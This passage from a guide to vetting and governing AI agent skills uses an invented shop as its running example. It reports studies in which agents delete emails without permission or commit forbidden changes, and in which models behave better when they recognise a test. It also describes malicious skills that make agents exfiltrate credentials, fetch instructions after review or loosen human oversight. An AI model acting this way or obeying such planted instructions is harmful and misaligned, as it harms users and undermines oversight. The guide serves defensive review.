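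Other rules have no agreed test. If a skill forbids legal advice, the agent may presumably still describe the shop's returns policy, but two lawyers could disagree about whether "the law gives you two years to complain" counts as legal advice. "Be fair to customers" is even harder to test, because treating everyone the same and making allowances for hardship can both be fair. The shop can collect examples of acceptable and unacceptable replies, have two people grade new replies separately, and report how often they agree. It can then claim that the agent passed those examples, but not that the agent is fair.

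Agents may also follow measurable rules more closely than rules about manner. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) examined an agent that helped people reflect in a randomised trial. In one of its studies, 72 per cent of replies kept to a two-sentence limit, and the scripted ending appeared in 98 per cent of sessions. But the agent praised the participant in about half its turns, despite a firm instruction against being too agreeable. Testing only the measurable rules would have made the agent seem more compliant than it was.

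An agent can also keep a rule by doing nothing. *NOMOS* (2026) therefore reports "safe completion", the share of runs that finish the task without a violation, and counts how often the agent acted. In its retail test, software that checked tool calls reduced violations from 188 to 40 in 456 runs, while the agent made almost as many changes to the shop's data as before. In the airline test, the agent made only a third as many changes but completed more tasks, because most of the blocked changes would have broken a rule. The violation count still covers only the clauses that somebody translated into checks.

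### When conditions change

Asking an agent about a rule is a poor substitute for observing whether it follows the rule. In *R2A-Sales* (2026), sales agents scored close to the maximum on static compliance, but their rate of safe action was low even when they knew the relevant rule.

Where an agent reads a rule can also matter. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that they could complete fully only by breaking a rule. The models broke the rule in 4.7 per cent of runs when the user had stated it, and in 32.2 per cent when it appeared in an internal document. Pressure to finish the task raised these figures to 8.5 and 43.6 per cent. In almost all the document cases under pressure, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before it acted. Lee and colleagues didn't test skills, but an agent often opens SKILL.md with a file-reading tool,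 as it would an internal document. A tester who types the four rules into the prompt may therefore get a better result than the installed skill will.

Other skills can change the result too. Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, placed pairs of skills for the same writing job in the context of seven models. The models followed 93 to 99 per cent of a skill's rules when it was alone, but only 61 to 62 per cent when the other was present, even though most of the rules were compatible. Adding an unrelated skill made no difference. Telling the models which skill had priority didn't restore compliance with the lost rules, but merging the two skills into one file with a correct worked example did.

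In ordinary use, an agent may open only one of the two skills. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, found that adding a similar skill in Claude Code reduced use of the original by 19.9 percentage points without reducing task completion. In one run, the project's skill forbade changing the state of its version control system, but the agent used a similar skill instead and committed the work. When a similar skill replaced the original, the final reply named it in only 0.9 per cent of cases, so the shop has to check the trace to notice the switch. The shop can remove duplicate skills and test with the installed catalogue, but an employee may still add a personal refund skill later.

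In longer sessions, the rule may drop out of the agent's context. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent was told to suggest emails for deletion but wait for permission before deleting any. It waited in every session until the software summarised the conversation. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Restating the instruction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions to 13. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reported no loss of control when the summary kept the constraints and a loss-of-control rate of 87 per cent when it left them out.

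Evidence from real coding sessions is weaker. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that agents broke 7 of 24 rules that a summary had dropped and 26 of 137 that it had kept, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Long conversations may also reduce compliance when the rule is still present. *SEQUOR* (2026) found that compliance declined over long conversations, and declined more when there were several rules.

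Logs may not reveal this decline. According to *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), agents forget prohibitions while still carrying out required actions. The shop's agent might still send every confirmation email but start promising dates. However, Kutomanov also cites an experiment in which the model continued to follow prohibitions well while doing a second task, so the pattern may depend on the kind of load. Tests with long, summarised conversations reduce the uncertainty, but only up to the length tested.

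A new model needs a new test. In Vasileva's study, GPT-5.4 Pro kept all the rules in 23.2 per cent of answers and GPT-5.5 in 64.2 per cent, and nobody could have derived the second score from the first. Splitting the work among several agents also changes the system. In *Governance at the Boundary*, systems using one small model lost 56 to 85 per cent of the facts needed to apply the rules as information passed between components, while those using gpt-4.1-mini lost only 3 to 6 per cent.

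Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use. Extra runs don't help if it recognises all of them, and Kaur points out that a clean result is then weaker evidence than the formula implies. Using real customer messages and a test system that looks like the live one makes tests harder to recognise. The shop can also audit a random sample of live refunds and compare the results with those from the test. A large difference would be a warning, but a small one wouldn't prove that the model can't recognise the test.

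### The comparison with human employees

Nobody can prove that an employee will always ask the customer either. A manager checks some refunds and accepts the remaining risk, so it would be unreasonable to demand certainty only from an agent. Medicine and engineering work with the same limits. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a well-known 1983 warning that observing no events doesn't mean there is no risk.

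Comparing people with agents is most useful when both handle the same cases. *SOCpilot* (2026) pairs 800 model runs on 200 security incidents with human decisions on the same incidents and checks both against the same policy. If the shop's employees failed to ask in 2 per cent of refunds and the agent in 1 per cent, the agent would be better than the employees at following this rule.

But an agent's mistakes can spread further than an employee's. If one of 100 employees misunderstands rule (b), the mistake affects about 1 per cent of refunds. If the agent misunderstands it, the mistake can affect every customer who words the request in a certain way, and a model update can introduce the misunderstanding overnight. An experienced employee also has a record from real work, whereas a new agent may have only test results. However, the shop can give an agent the same difficult case 300 times and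 read every trace, which it could hardly do with an employee.

### How to state the result

Organisations often publish too little to support even a simple calculation. In nine public documents about advanced models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Kaur proposes a reporting template for clean results, and the shop could use a shorter one.

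The invented example below is for rule (b). The bound uses only the 260 of the 300 runs that included a payment. A single violation would have raised the bound to 1.8 per cent. The line on useful work shows whether the agent still did its job while keeping the rule. An approver can use the last two lines to decide which further tests to request and when the result stops being valid.

```
Claim:        We found no payment without the customer's consent in
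              260 test refunds. For similar conversations, the 95%
              upper bound on the violation rate is 1.2%, or about
              120 violations in 10,000 refunds.
System:       [versions of skill, model, harness and tools];
              exchange-item and order-status also installed
Violation:    issue_refund comes before the customer has accepted
              this amount
Requests:     300 different ones, drawn at random from last month's
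              refund messages
One trial:    one complete conversation in a fresh session; each
              request run once
Rule applied: 260 runs with a payment
Violations:   0
Grading:      a program checked the amounts and the order of events;
              two people separately read all 260 customer replies
              and agreed on every one
Useful work:  288 of 300 conversations ended as the policy requires
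Not tested:   summarised conversations, other refund skills,
              deliberate attempts to trick the agent
Valid until:  the skill, model, harness, tools or installed skills
              change, and for three months at most
```

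## Vetting skills written outside the organisation

The shop's own staff wrote refund-request. Suppose they now find a skill called parcel-status on a public registry. It answers customers who ask where their parcel is, and its folder contains instructions and a script that queries the carrier's tracking service. Nobody at the shop knows the author, and a malicious author could do harm through either the instructions or the script.

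The script is ordinary code, so unless the harness isolates it, it runs with the permissions of the person who started the agent and can read any file that person can read. The model normally sees only the script's output, so the script could send customer data to a stranger and still return the correct delivery date.

A skill's instructions can do harm even without any code, because the agent follows them with its own tools. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the actions a skill declares from all the actions the agent is able to take. A user who installs a skill has usually thought only about the declared actions, but the instructions can direct the agent to take any of the others. For example, parcel-status declares that it looks up an order and queries the carrier, but its instructions could also tell the agent to use issue_refund or send_email.

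What a skill can access depends on the harness that runs it. The same skill runs in an isolated environment through Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local permissions in Claude Code, unless someone turns on Claude Code's isolation modes.

### How many public skills are malicious

Published estimates of the share of skills that are unsafe range from 0.16 to more than 40 per cent, mainly because some surveys count skills that could do harm and others count confirmed attacks.

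Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills: A Data-Driven Analysis of Claude Skills*, measured what skills could do. They collected the 40,285 skills listed on skills.sh on 5 February 2026. A language model read each skill's name, description and SKILL.md and assigned a risk level, assuming the worst case:

| Level | What the skill could do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | nothing risky | 54% |
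| L1 | expose private data | 5% |
| L2 | change something, for example by sending an email | 30% |
| L3 | cause serious harm, for example by running any command or moving money | 9% |

The published shares add up to 98 per cent. Refund-request would probably be L3 because it moves money, although nobody wrote it to do harm. The survey therefore shows how many skills need tight permissions, not how many are malicious. The model didn't read the scripts, so it could have given an L0 to a skill with harmless text and a harmful script.

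*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for vulnerabilities in skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and found them in 26.1 per cent. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Not Mention This to the User* that this often-quoted figure doesn't separate malicious skills from carelessly written ones.

Their own study is the best evidence of actual attacks. They collected 98,380 skills from two registries in January 2026 and used pattern rules and a language model to pick out 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each of these in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its behaviour. Of these, 762 did something suspicious, and two researchers reviewed them all and confirmed 157 as malicious. Those 157 are 0.16 per cent of the collection, and a single actor made more than half of them. The researchers didn't run the other 94,093 skills, so the true number could be higher.

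Two later counts are slightly higher. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills from seven registries and confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious, or 0.27 per cent. The security company ESET counted over 3,000 malicious skills among nearly 900,000, according to Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026). ESET's count of malicious skills rose fivefold between March and May, but the number of skills it scanned rose 15-fold, so the malicious share fell from about 1 to 0.3 per cent.

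One registry can be far worse than the average. In February 2026, the security firm Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (12 per cent) on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw (The Hacker News, *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users*, 2026). The highest figures are counts of scanner warnings. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's own scanner marked 41.93 per cent of ClawHub skills as suspicious, while Cisco's flagged 16.74 per cent.

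### How an attack reaches a user

Li and colleagues sort the risks by the stage of a skill's life at which they arise, and list 19 scenarios in seven categories. These are some of them:

| Stage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Creation | The author puts harmful instructions in the text or harmful code in a script. |
| Distribution | An attacker publishes a lookalike, inflates its download count or takes over an honest author's account. |
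| Deployment | A user approves an image converter and unknowingly gives it access to files and the network. |
| Execution | The agent reads harmful instructions on an outside page, or a script sends secrets away. |

Seven documented incidents cover 11 of the 19 scenarios. For some of the others, the only evidence is reasoning about how the format works. Li and colleagues treat the stages as a cycle, because an update sends a skill through distribution again while the installed copies keep their old approval.

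Attackers used this cycle on skills.sh in July 2026. They copied existing skills under similar names and made no harmful changes at first, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Once the copies had enough downloads, the attackers added instructions that made agents collect passwords and access keys and send them out. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the primary report, shows the skills trending on the registry on 11 July. Zenity's researchers noticed them only late on 1 August, by which time the displayed install counter had passed 1.7 million.

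The number of victims may be lower than that, because one user can install a skill many times and attackers can inflate the counter. The platforms removed the skills within 12 hours of being told, but copies survived in other repositories and on users' computers, and the format has no way to recall them. An organisation that reviewed one of these skills while it was harmless and then accepted updates automatically would have received the harmful version.

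### Who published the skill and what it contains

The first step in vetting parcel-status is to find out who published it. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. Li and colleagues cite an analysis that traced at least 1,184 malicious skills there to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. A familiar name doesn't reliably identify the publisher, since 46.3 per cent of the listings in Ling and colleagues' survey shared a name with another listing. If the listing gives the carrier as the publisher, the shop should start from the carrier's website and follow its link to the repository.

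Next, someone should read every file, starting with the description, which reaches the model even if the agent never opens the skill. This doesn't usually take long, because a typical SKILL.md is only two or three pages. A plain text editor is safer than a formatted view, which can hide comments. The reader should be especially suspicious of instructions to install something else first, because 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found used fake prerequisites.

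The reader then lists every tool, network address and secret that the skill uses and compares the list with its task. For parcel-status, the result might be:

| | Found in the files | Needed for tracking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | lookup_order, send_email | lookup_order | use an agent that has neither send_email nor issue_refund |
| Network addresses | the carrier's service, the author's online guide | the carrier's service | block all other addresses |
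| Secrets | every password and key in the script's environment | the carrier's access key | give the script only this key |
| Software packages | one, with no version number | yes | fix the version |

The third row could show an attack or a lazy shortcut. The shop doesn't have to decide which, because the script never receives the passwords and so can't leak them.

### What scanners catch and miss

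Scanners can find things that a tired reader overlooks. Most inspect the files, while a few run the skill:

| Scanner | What it inspects | Evidence about its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco skill-scanner | text and scripts, using rules and optionally a language model | independent tests |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | text and scripts, using rules and optionally a language model | independent tests |
| VirusTotal | files, using many antivirus engines | comparisons with other scanners, but no measured error rate for skills |
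| AI-Infra-Guard | skill files, using a language model | developers' figures only |
| AI Total | an agent's behaviour while it uses the skill | the vendor's description, with no error rates |

Developers report high detection rates for two skill scanners. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports that AI-Infra-Guard, with the strongest models, caught nearly every malicious skill in a test built by the same team. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and raised no alarm on 270 harmless ones. However, the harmless skills were artificial and designed to contain nothing malicious. Real skills often read passwords or contact servers for good reasons, which a scanner could mistake for an attack.

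*MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a larger independent test, had less encouraging results. It combined public collections into a set of 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills and tested three off-the-shelf scanners on it. The two scanners that rarely flagged harmless skills caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones, and the third, which was more sensitive, flagged many harmless skills.

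The researchers also trained three detectors. The best one caught 95.6 per cent of the malicious skills from sources it hadn't seen in training, but it also flagged 62.4 per cent of the harmless ones from those sources. If 30 of 10,000 public skills were malicious, which is close to the MalSkills and ESET counts, the detector would catch about 29 of them and also flag some 6,200 harmless skills, so only about one warning in 220 would be correct.

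Scanners also miss subtler problems. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners together caught about half of the instructions that loosen human oversight, and 72 per cent of their warnings were wrong.

Scanners rarely agree on which skills to flag. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) compared VirusTotal, a set of fixed rules and SkillSpector on 67,453 skills. Only 0.69 per cent of the skills had warnings from all three scanners, and 81.9 per cent of the flagged skills had a warning from just one. Some disagreement is natural, since an antivirus engine and a language model look for different things, but it means that a clean result from one scanner is weak evidence that a skill is safe. Of the 400 malicious skills that MalSkills confirmed, 262 were in three registries that already claimed to run security checks.

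A warning may also describe a risk that comes with the skill's purpose. On skills.sh, Gen Agent Trust Hub (2026) failed an Instagram skill because it can publish posts and reads strangers' comments, which could contain instructions that the agent follows. That risk is real, but any skill for managing comments has it. The shop should use two scanners of different kinds and have a person check each warning against the skill's files.

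### Running the skill with fake credentials

The shop then runs parcel-status on an isolated machine, with an invented customer, a fake order and a dummy access key. Software outside the agent records every file the skill opens and every address it contacts. The shop should reject the skill if the dummy key goes anywhere except to the carrier, or if the script opens files unrelated to parcels.

Liu and colleagues' procedure is a good model. They ran each skill three to five times with different inputs, starting it through its documented commands and with requests that a language model wrote from its description. They limited each run to 60 seconds, so they could have missed a skill that waits longer before doing harm. A malicious skill may also act only on a certain date or after a certain request. The shop can run the skill for a few days and change the machine's clock, but it can't test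 every possible trigger.

The organisation should also compare the agent's settings and standing instructions before and after the test run. Agents read these files at the start of each session, so an instruction a skill adds to them stays in effect after the skill is deleted.

Zenity sells this kind of test as AI Total. It has an agent use a skill in a sandbox with bait credentials and compares the skill's actual behaviour with its stated behaviour. Passing this test doesn't show that the agent will follow the skill's rules, so parcel-status still needs the constraint tests described earlier.

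### Fixing the version and signing a copy

After the review, the shop has to make sure that its agents load the files it reviewed. It packs the folder into one archive and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single letter produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same hash. Before an agent loads the skill, software recomputes the hash and blocks the skill if it differs. Pinning the skill this way would have kept out the July campaign's later changes.

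The hash covers only what is in the archive. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm SafeDep, in which a script named a package without a version number. Each run downloaded the newest version, so an attacker could publish a harmful one after the review without changing the skill. The shop therefore also fixes the version and hash of every package.

When a skill's author publishes an update, a reviewer compares it with the approved version line by line, because even a small edit, such as deleting the word "not", can reverse an instruction. Li and colleagues suggest requiring new approval only when a change exceeds some threshold, since people resent approving every small edit, but an organisation with a few dozen outside skills can read every change.

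Finally, the shop stores the approved copy internally and signs it. A digital signature shows that somebody with a particular private key signed exactly these files, so it proves origin and integrity. It doesn't prove good behaviour. A malicious author can sign a malicious skill, and a thief who steals an honest author's key can sign in that author's name. The shop's own signature is more useful because it can stand for a review that the shop knows about, provided that only people allowed to approve skills can use the key. With it, the shop keeps a record of where the files came from:

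```
Skill:      parcel-status
Source:     [repository and exact revision]
SHA-256:    [hash of the archive]
Packages:   [name, version and hash of each]
Network:    the carrier's tracking service only
Secrets:    the carrier's access key only
Reviewed:   [names, date, scanner results, sandbox record]
```

### Instructions that arrive after the review

None of these steps protects the shop if the skill fetches its instructions while it runs. Constantin (2026) reported in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* that the security firm AIR tested this with a harmless skill that got past Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners. The skill sent the agent to an online documentation page, which AIR controlled and changed after the review. The skill's own files stayed the same, so their hash and any signature would have remained valid. AIR says the skill reached 26,000 agents, but The Hacker News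 (2026) later reported that only AIR has vouched for that figure.

AIR also scanned 142,836 published skills and, according to Li and colleagues, found that 17,822 (12.5 per cent) referred to outside instructions that somebody else could change. Most of these may be ordinary links to documentation, but a reviewer can't know what the linked pages will contain later.

Parcel-status has such a link to its author's guide. The shop can save the guide in the references folder, review it with everything else and remove the link. It can't do this with tracking data, which has to be current. A carrier's free-text message could in principle contain instructions, so the shop could change the script to return only a date and one of a few fixed codes, such as "in transit" or "delivered". If a skill can't work without fetching new instructions, the shop should reject it or treat whoever controls those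 instructions as having direct access to its agent.

### Curated catalogues

A small company may not have anyone who can do all this. It can instead get its skills from a curated catalogue, whose operator checks them first. Chainguard, a software security company, offers one. Techzine reports that Chainguard collects skills automatically, assesses them against security and quality rules, and fixes problems before developers can use the skills. It checks each skill again after an update and keeps a verifiable history of changes and assessments. It plans to add broader rules and to accept companies' own skills.

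The service would replace much of the shop's work in tracking versions and reviewing updates. Techzine's article describes it as Chainguard announced it and gives no rates of missed attacks or false alarms, so it is harder to say how many malicious skills such a catalogue stops. A buyer should ask for those rates, and ask whether Chainguard runs the skills or only reads them and how it handles links to outside instructions. Li and colleagues advise catalogue operators to state what their review establishes, because a scan is not enough to justify calling a skill "vetted".

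General rules also can't cover a particular company's policies. A tracking skill could pass every security check and still tell the agent to offer customers a refund when a parcel is late. Many shops would welcome that, but here the agent might promise a customer 260 euros before a manager had seen the case.

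## Approving, releasing and withdrawing skills in an organisation

The shop's test report for refund-request gives an upper bound of 1.2 per cent on payments without the customer's consent. Somebody has to decide whether that is low enough. The skill's author shouldn't make this decision alone, since authors usually want to see their work in use. Six months later, someone may need to know who approved the skill, which version the agents load and how to stop them loading it.

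The skill therefore needs an owner before anyone reviews it. The owner should be a named person with authority over the procedure. Here that is the head of customer service, who hears about a new refund limit before the developers do. *How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest* (Trent, 2026) recommends removing any skill that has no owner. In TechTarget Japan's *増殖する「野良Skills」が新たな技術的負債になる* (2026), an engineer at QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI company, gives two more reasons for having an owner: teams that don't know about one another's skills duplicate them, and a skill that worked at first may give worse results with newer models.

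### A risk tier based on the tools

Few organisations can check every skill as thoroughly as refund-request. A simple way to sort them is by the worst thing the agent's tools can do:

| Level | What the tool can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | look something up | lookup_order |
| 2. Draft | prepare something that a person must approve or send | a tool that saves an email as a draft |
| 3. Write | change something that the shop can restore | a tool that adds a note to an order |
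| 4. Irreversible act | do something that the shop can't reliably undo | issue_refund, send_email |

If r(t) is the level of tool t, then

tier of the skill = the highest r(t) among all tools the agent can call while using it.

A skill's tier depends on all the tools its agent can call, including those the skill never mentions. A shop's order-status skill that only looks up orders is in tier 4 if the agent also has issue_refund. The shop can move the skill to tier 1 by running it on an agent that has only lookup_order, which is also safer.

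A web browser can send data as well as read it, because an agent can put a customer's data into the address it requests from a stranger's site. Unless software limits the browser to approved sites, it belongs at level 4, as does an unrestricted shell. Reading alone can also do harm if the data are sensitive, so the shop might put a skill that opens customers' medical certificates in tier 3.

Each tier needs the checks of the tiers below it as well as its own:

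| Tier | Checks added | Who approves | Approval lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | schema check, security scan, trigger tests | software, if every check passes | 12 months |
| 2 | paired trial, a sample of drafts read by a person | the owner | 6 months |
| 3 | process and constraint tests, proof that the shop can restore changed data | the owner and a reviewer who didn't write the skill | 6 months |
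| 4 | enforced controls for the costliest rules, a stated upper bound on violations, staged release, a practised recall | as in tier 3, plus the person responsible for the irreversible tool | 3 months |

A skill from outside the organisation needs full vetting, whatever its tier. The periods in the last column are a starting point. A change to the skill, model, harness or tools ends the approval before the period is over.

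### Which decisions software can make

Software can make most of the decisions that stop a skill. It can reject a package that has no owner, fails the schema check or differs from the reviewed files. It can also calculate the tier from the agent's list of tools, disable a skill on its expiry date and suspend it after a serious violation. If software stops a harmless refund skill by mistake, employees handle refunds themselves for a few hours. Approving a skill by mistake can do much more harm, so a person should approve any skill above tier 1.

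People also have to decide whether a scanner's warning matters, what an ambiguous rule means, when to allow an exception and when to lift a suspension. For refund-request, the reviewer checks that the evidence supports the claim of at most 1.2 per cent. The owner decides whether the shop can accept that risk, and the head of payments has to agree because the skill uses the payment system.

A language model can help prepare these decisions. Port, which sells a registry for engineering teams, offers an AI reviewer that assesses each skill's description and recommends approving, revising or rejecting the skill. This can help a human reviewer choose what to read first, but a good description doesn't show that the agent waits for the customer's consent.

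A company may need a lawyer to determine whether a new skill changes its duties under the EU AI Act. The Act places duties on AI systems and on the companies that provide or deploy them, and has no separate category for skills. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name, while the deployer uses it, so a shop that built its own agent may be both. Handling refunds is not one of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but a new skill can change what an agent is for. If the shop added a skill called screen-applicants for ranking job applications, it would be using the agent for recruitment, which is on the list. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose like this can become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties such as risk management and technical documentation, although there are exceptions for some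 narrow or preparatory tasks. The approval form should therefore include a question about whether a skill gives the agent a new purpose. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The registry record

After the approval, the registry record for refund-request could look like this:

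| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | refund-request 1.3.0 | telling versions apart |
| Files | SHA-256 hash, repository and exact revision | checking that an agent loads what the reviewer read |
| Purpose | refunds for shop orders; no exchanges, no vouchers | noticing when someone uses the skill for something else |
| Owner | Maria Lind, head of customer service; deputy: Jonas Berg | knowing whom to call |
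| Tier | 4, because of issue_refund and send_email | choosing the checks |
| Tools | lookup_order, issue_refund, send_email, refund_amount.py | finding affected skills when a tool changes |
| Enforced controls | 200-euro limit and approval code in the payment system; consent button in the customer's account | knowing which rules don't depend on the model |
| Evidence | test report for this hash, with the versions of the model and harness | repeating the tests |
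| Review | reviewer's name, date, open objections | showing that the author didn't approve the skill alone |
| Approval | names of the owner and the head of payments, date, conditions | showing who accepted the remaining risk |
| Release stage | limited: 5% of refund conversations, up to 50 euros | knowing what the agent may do today |
| Installed in | customer service agent; two test systems | finding copies |
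| Expiry | three months after approval | forcing a new decision |
| Withdrawal | fall back to refunds by employees; Lind, Berg or the duty engineer may disable the skill | acting quickly without a meeting |

The shop and its people are invented. "Installed in" is the hardest field to keep accurate, because anyone who can read the folder can copy it.

### Releasing the skill in stages

The shop can start by removing the agent's access to issue_refund and send_email. The agent then only prepares refunds, and an employee checks and pays them, so refund-request is temporarily in tier 2. If employees often have to correct the amount, the shop finds out about the problem before it pays anyone the wrong sum.

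Suppose the shop handles 200 refund conversations a day. It could then continue like this:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Conversations | Who reads the traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | prepare refunds | 20 a day for a week | the employee who pays |
| Limited | pay up to 50 euros | 10 a day for two weeks | the reviewer reads all of them |
| Wider | pay under the full rules | 50 a day for two weeks | the reviewer reads every refund above 200 euros and ten others a day |
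| Full | pay under the full rules | all | the owner's team reads a random sample each week |

Software should assign the conversations at random. If employees pick simple cases for the new agent, the results will look too good.

The limited stage is too small to show that violations are rare. Even if all 140 conversations end in a payment and the reviewer finds no violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is 2.1 per cent, which is worse than the test result. The stage is still useful because it exposes the agent to real customers while limiting the damage. If the agent pays without consent in 1 per cent of refunds, the shop can expect one or two of these payments in those two weeks, compared with 28 if it had released the skill to everyone. A single payment without consent should return the agent to the draft stage.

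Some registries make a staged release difficult. According to Google Cloud's *Manage skills*, each skill in Google's Agent Registry has one default revision. When an administrator activates another revision, every agent that relies on the default gets it. To try a version on 5 per cent of conversations, the shop would have to divide the traffic itself, for example by sending that share to a second agent.

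During full use, the owner watches complaints, the weekly sample and the calls the payment system refuses. A sudden rise in refused calls may mean the agent has started to misread a rule, even though no customer has lost money. Four weeks before the approval expires, the registry should remind the owner to order new tests, because the skill might otherwise switch itself off during the Christmas returns.

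### What current products record and block

Several companies now sell registries that accept skills. AWS (2026) announced general availability of AWS Agent Registry in August 2026. Google has a registry for developers and separate controls in Gemini Enterprise, its assistant for office workers. Google Cloud's *Manage skills* for Gemini Enterprise describes those controls and has the same title as the developers' guide. Microsoft lists skills in Azure API Center, a catalogue in its cloud service. JFrog, which stores and scans software packages for companies, describes its registry in *Get Started with the Skills Registry*.

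| Product | Records | Blocks | Leaves to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Agent Registry | name, version, description, status, a log of every action in the registry | finding records that nobody has approved | the approval checks, and which skills agents actually load |
| Google Agent Registry | description, active version, revision history | loading and downloading draft or disabled skills | the approval step, and who may activate a version |
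| Gemini Enterprise | each skill's state, the reason for a suspension | use of suspended or disabled skills; optionally, sharing without approval | what the approver should check |
| Azure API Center | source address, allowed tools, contact, lifecycle stage | nothing merely by listing a skill | making agents load only listed skills |
| JFrog Skills Registry | unchangeable versions, scan results, contents | installation of skills that its scanner marks as suspicious or malicious; in a preview, use of skills that break a policy | tests of the company's own rules, and choosing who is exempt |

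AWS's registry tracks the approval status of each record, but customers have to build the approval workflow themselves. A record moves from draft to pending approval and then to approved or rejected, and goes back to draft if its publisher changes it. AWS advises customers to check for duplicates, run a security scan and have a person sign off. The registry sends a signal when a record is waiting for approval, and the customer's software can respond to it.

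AWS's *Comprehensive registry migration guide* describes one rule for automatic approval, APPROVE_ALL, which applies to a whole registry. An organisation that wants to automate only tier 1 can keep those skills in a separate registry or have its own software approve them. Submitting a record and changing its status need different permissions, so an organisation can stop authors from approving their own skills, but it has to set this up. When Classmethod tried the preview version, the approve button appeared on a record the tester had just submitted.

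An AWS record doesn't have to contain the skill's files. AWS's *Concepts and terminology*, written for the preview, lists a name and description, with optional documentation and details of where to find the package. The standard fields in AWS's *RegistryRecordSummary* don't include an owner, a risk tier or an expiry date, so a customer has to add these to the record's free-form metadata. The registry also can't update skill records automatically from a web address, as it can for MCP servers. If a developer changes refund-request but forgets to update its record, the record will describe an old version.

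Google Cloud's *Skill Registry overview* describes each skill revision in Google's Agent Registry as a fixed snapshot. A skill can go from draft to active without a "pending approval" state. The role Google Cloud recommends for managing skills allows editing, activating, disabling and deleting them, so a company that wants two people involved has to define narrower roles.

JFrog's controls act closest to the moment of use, but they have many conditions. *Govern the Skills Registry* explains that a policy blocks a skill when an agent invokes it only if an administrator has turned on a preview feature. Without the preview, people can write policies and see them listed, but the policies don't block any skills. One type of policy is a list of allowed skills. Members with the Model Governor role can use unknown skills without a scan or a policy check. In Cursor, a coding tool, the full text of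 a blocked skill still reaches the model, because Cursor loads it into the conversation regardless of the skill's status.

JFrog's example of its required fields puts "slug" and "version" at the top level of SKILL.md. The open specification doesn't allow either field there, so a file written this way would fail the open validator.

Companies that make agents offer controls on the user's side. Since December 2025, Anthropic has let administrators of company accounts distribute skills to all their users, and Trent mentions Claude Code's managed settings as a way to allow only approved skills. OpenAI's Codex can load skills from a system folder, so an administrator can install them for everyone on a machine. On GitHub, a company can require named people to approve any change to a skill's folder. But giving everyone the approved refund-request skill doesn't by itself stop an employee from adding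 another version. The shop has to find out whether each harness can also block skills that aren't on a list.

### What happens after an agent loads the skill

Port argued in October 2026 that a registry governs a skill while it is stored, but not while an agent is using it. The registry shows that Maria Lind approved version 1.3.0, but not whether an agent opened it before paying a customer this morning. AWS recognises the same gap and plans to enforce policies when agents are invoked, to connect "approved for use" with "used as approved".

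Google connects its registry to a gateway, which checks the registry before it lets an agent reach a tool. The gateway controls access to the issue_refund tool, but an agent with legitimate access could still be following an old copy of the refund-request skill from somebody's laptop.

To close the gap, the shop needs a log entry for every run:

```
Run:        88213, 14:01 to 14:07
Agent:      customer service, [versions of model and harness]
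Skill:      refund-request 1.3.0, [hash], loaded at 14:01
            from the registry
Calls:      lookup_order 4471; refund_amount.py, result 245;
            issue_refund 245
Blocked:    issue_refund 245 at 14:03, no approval code
Consent:    button pressed at 14:05 by the customer
Approval:   one-time code issued at 14:06 by [manager]
```

The harness and the payment system should write this log, because a model could leave something out. An auditor can compare the log with the registry to find three problems that the registry alone doesn't show: hashes that nobody approved, refunds by agents that never loaded the skill, and withdrawn versions that are still in use.

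The log records that the agent loaded the rules, but not whether it still had them in its context when it paid. If an employee pastes the skill's text into a chat, there is no loading event to record. The log also contains customer data, so the shop has to restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it.

Loading skills from a central server makes logging easier. Port describes a server with one tool that lists the available skills and another that loads a skill when a task matches it. Agents fetch the list at the start of every session. Such a server can record each load, and if the organisation withdraws a skill, the next session's list will not include it.

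### How copies drift away from their source

Most skills don't come from such a server, because people copy them. Gao and colleagues, in their study of July 2026, compared 18,463 skills from the registry skills.sh with 23,199 skills in ordinary GitHub projects. They looked for skills with the same name and measured how similar the texts were:

similarity = 2L / (a + b).

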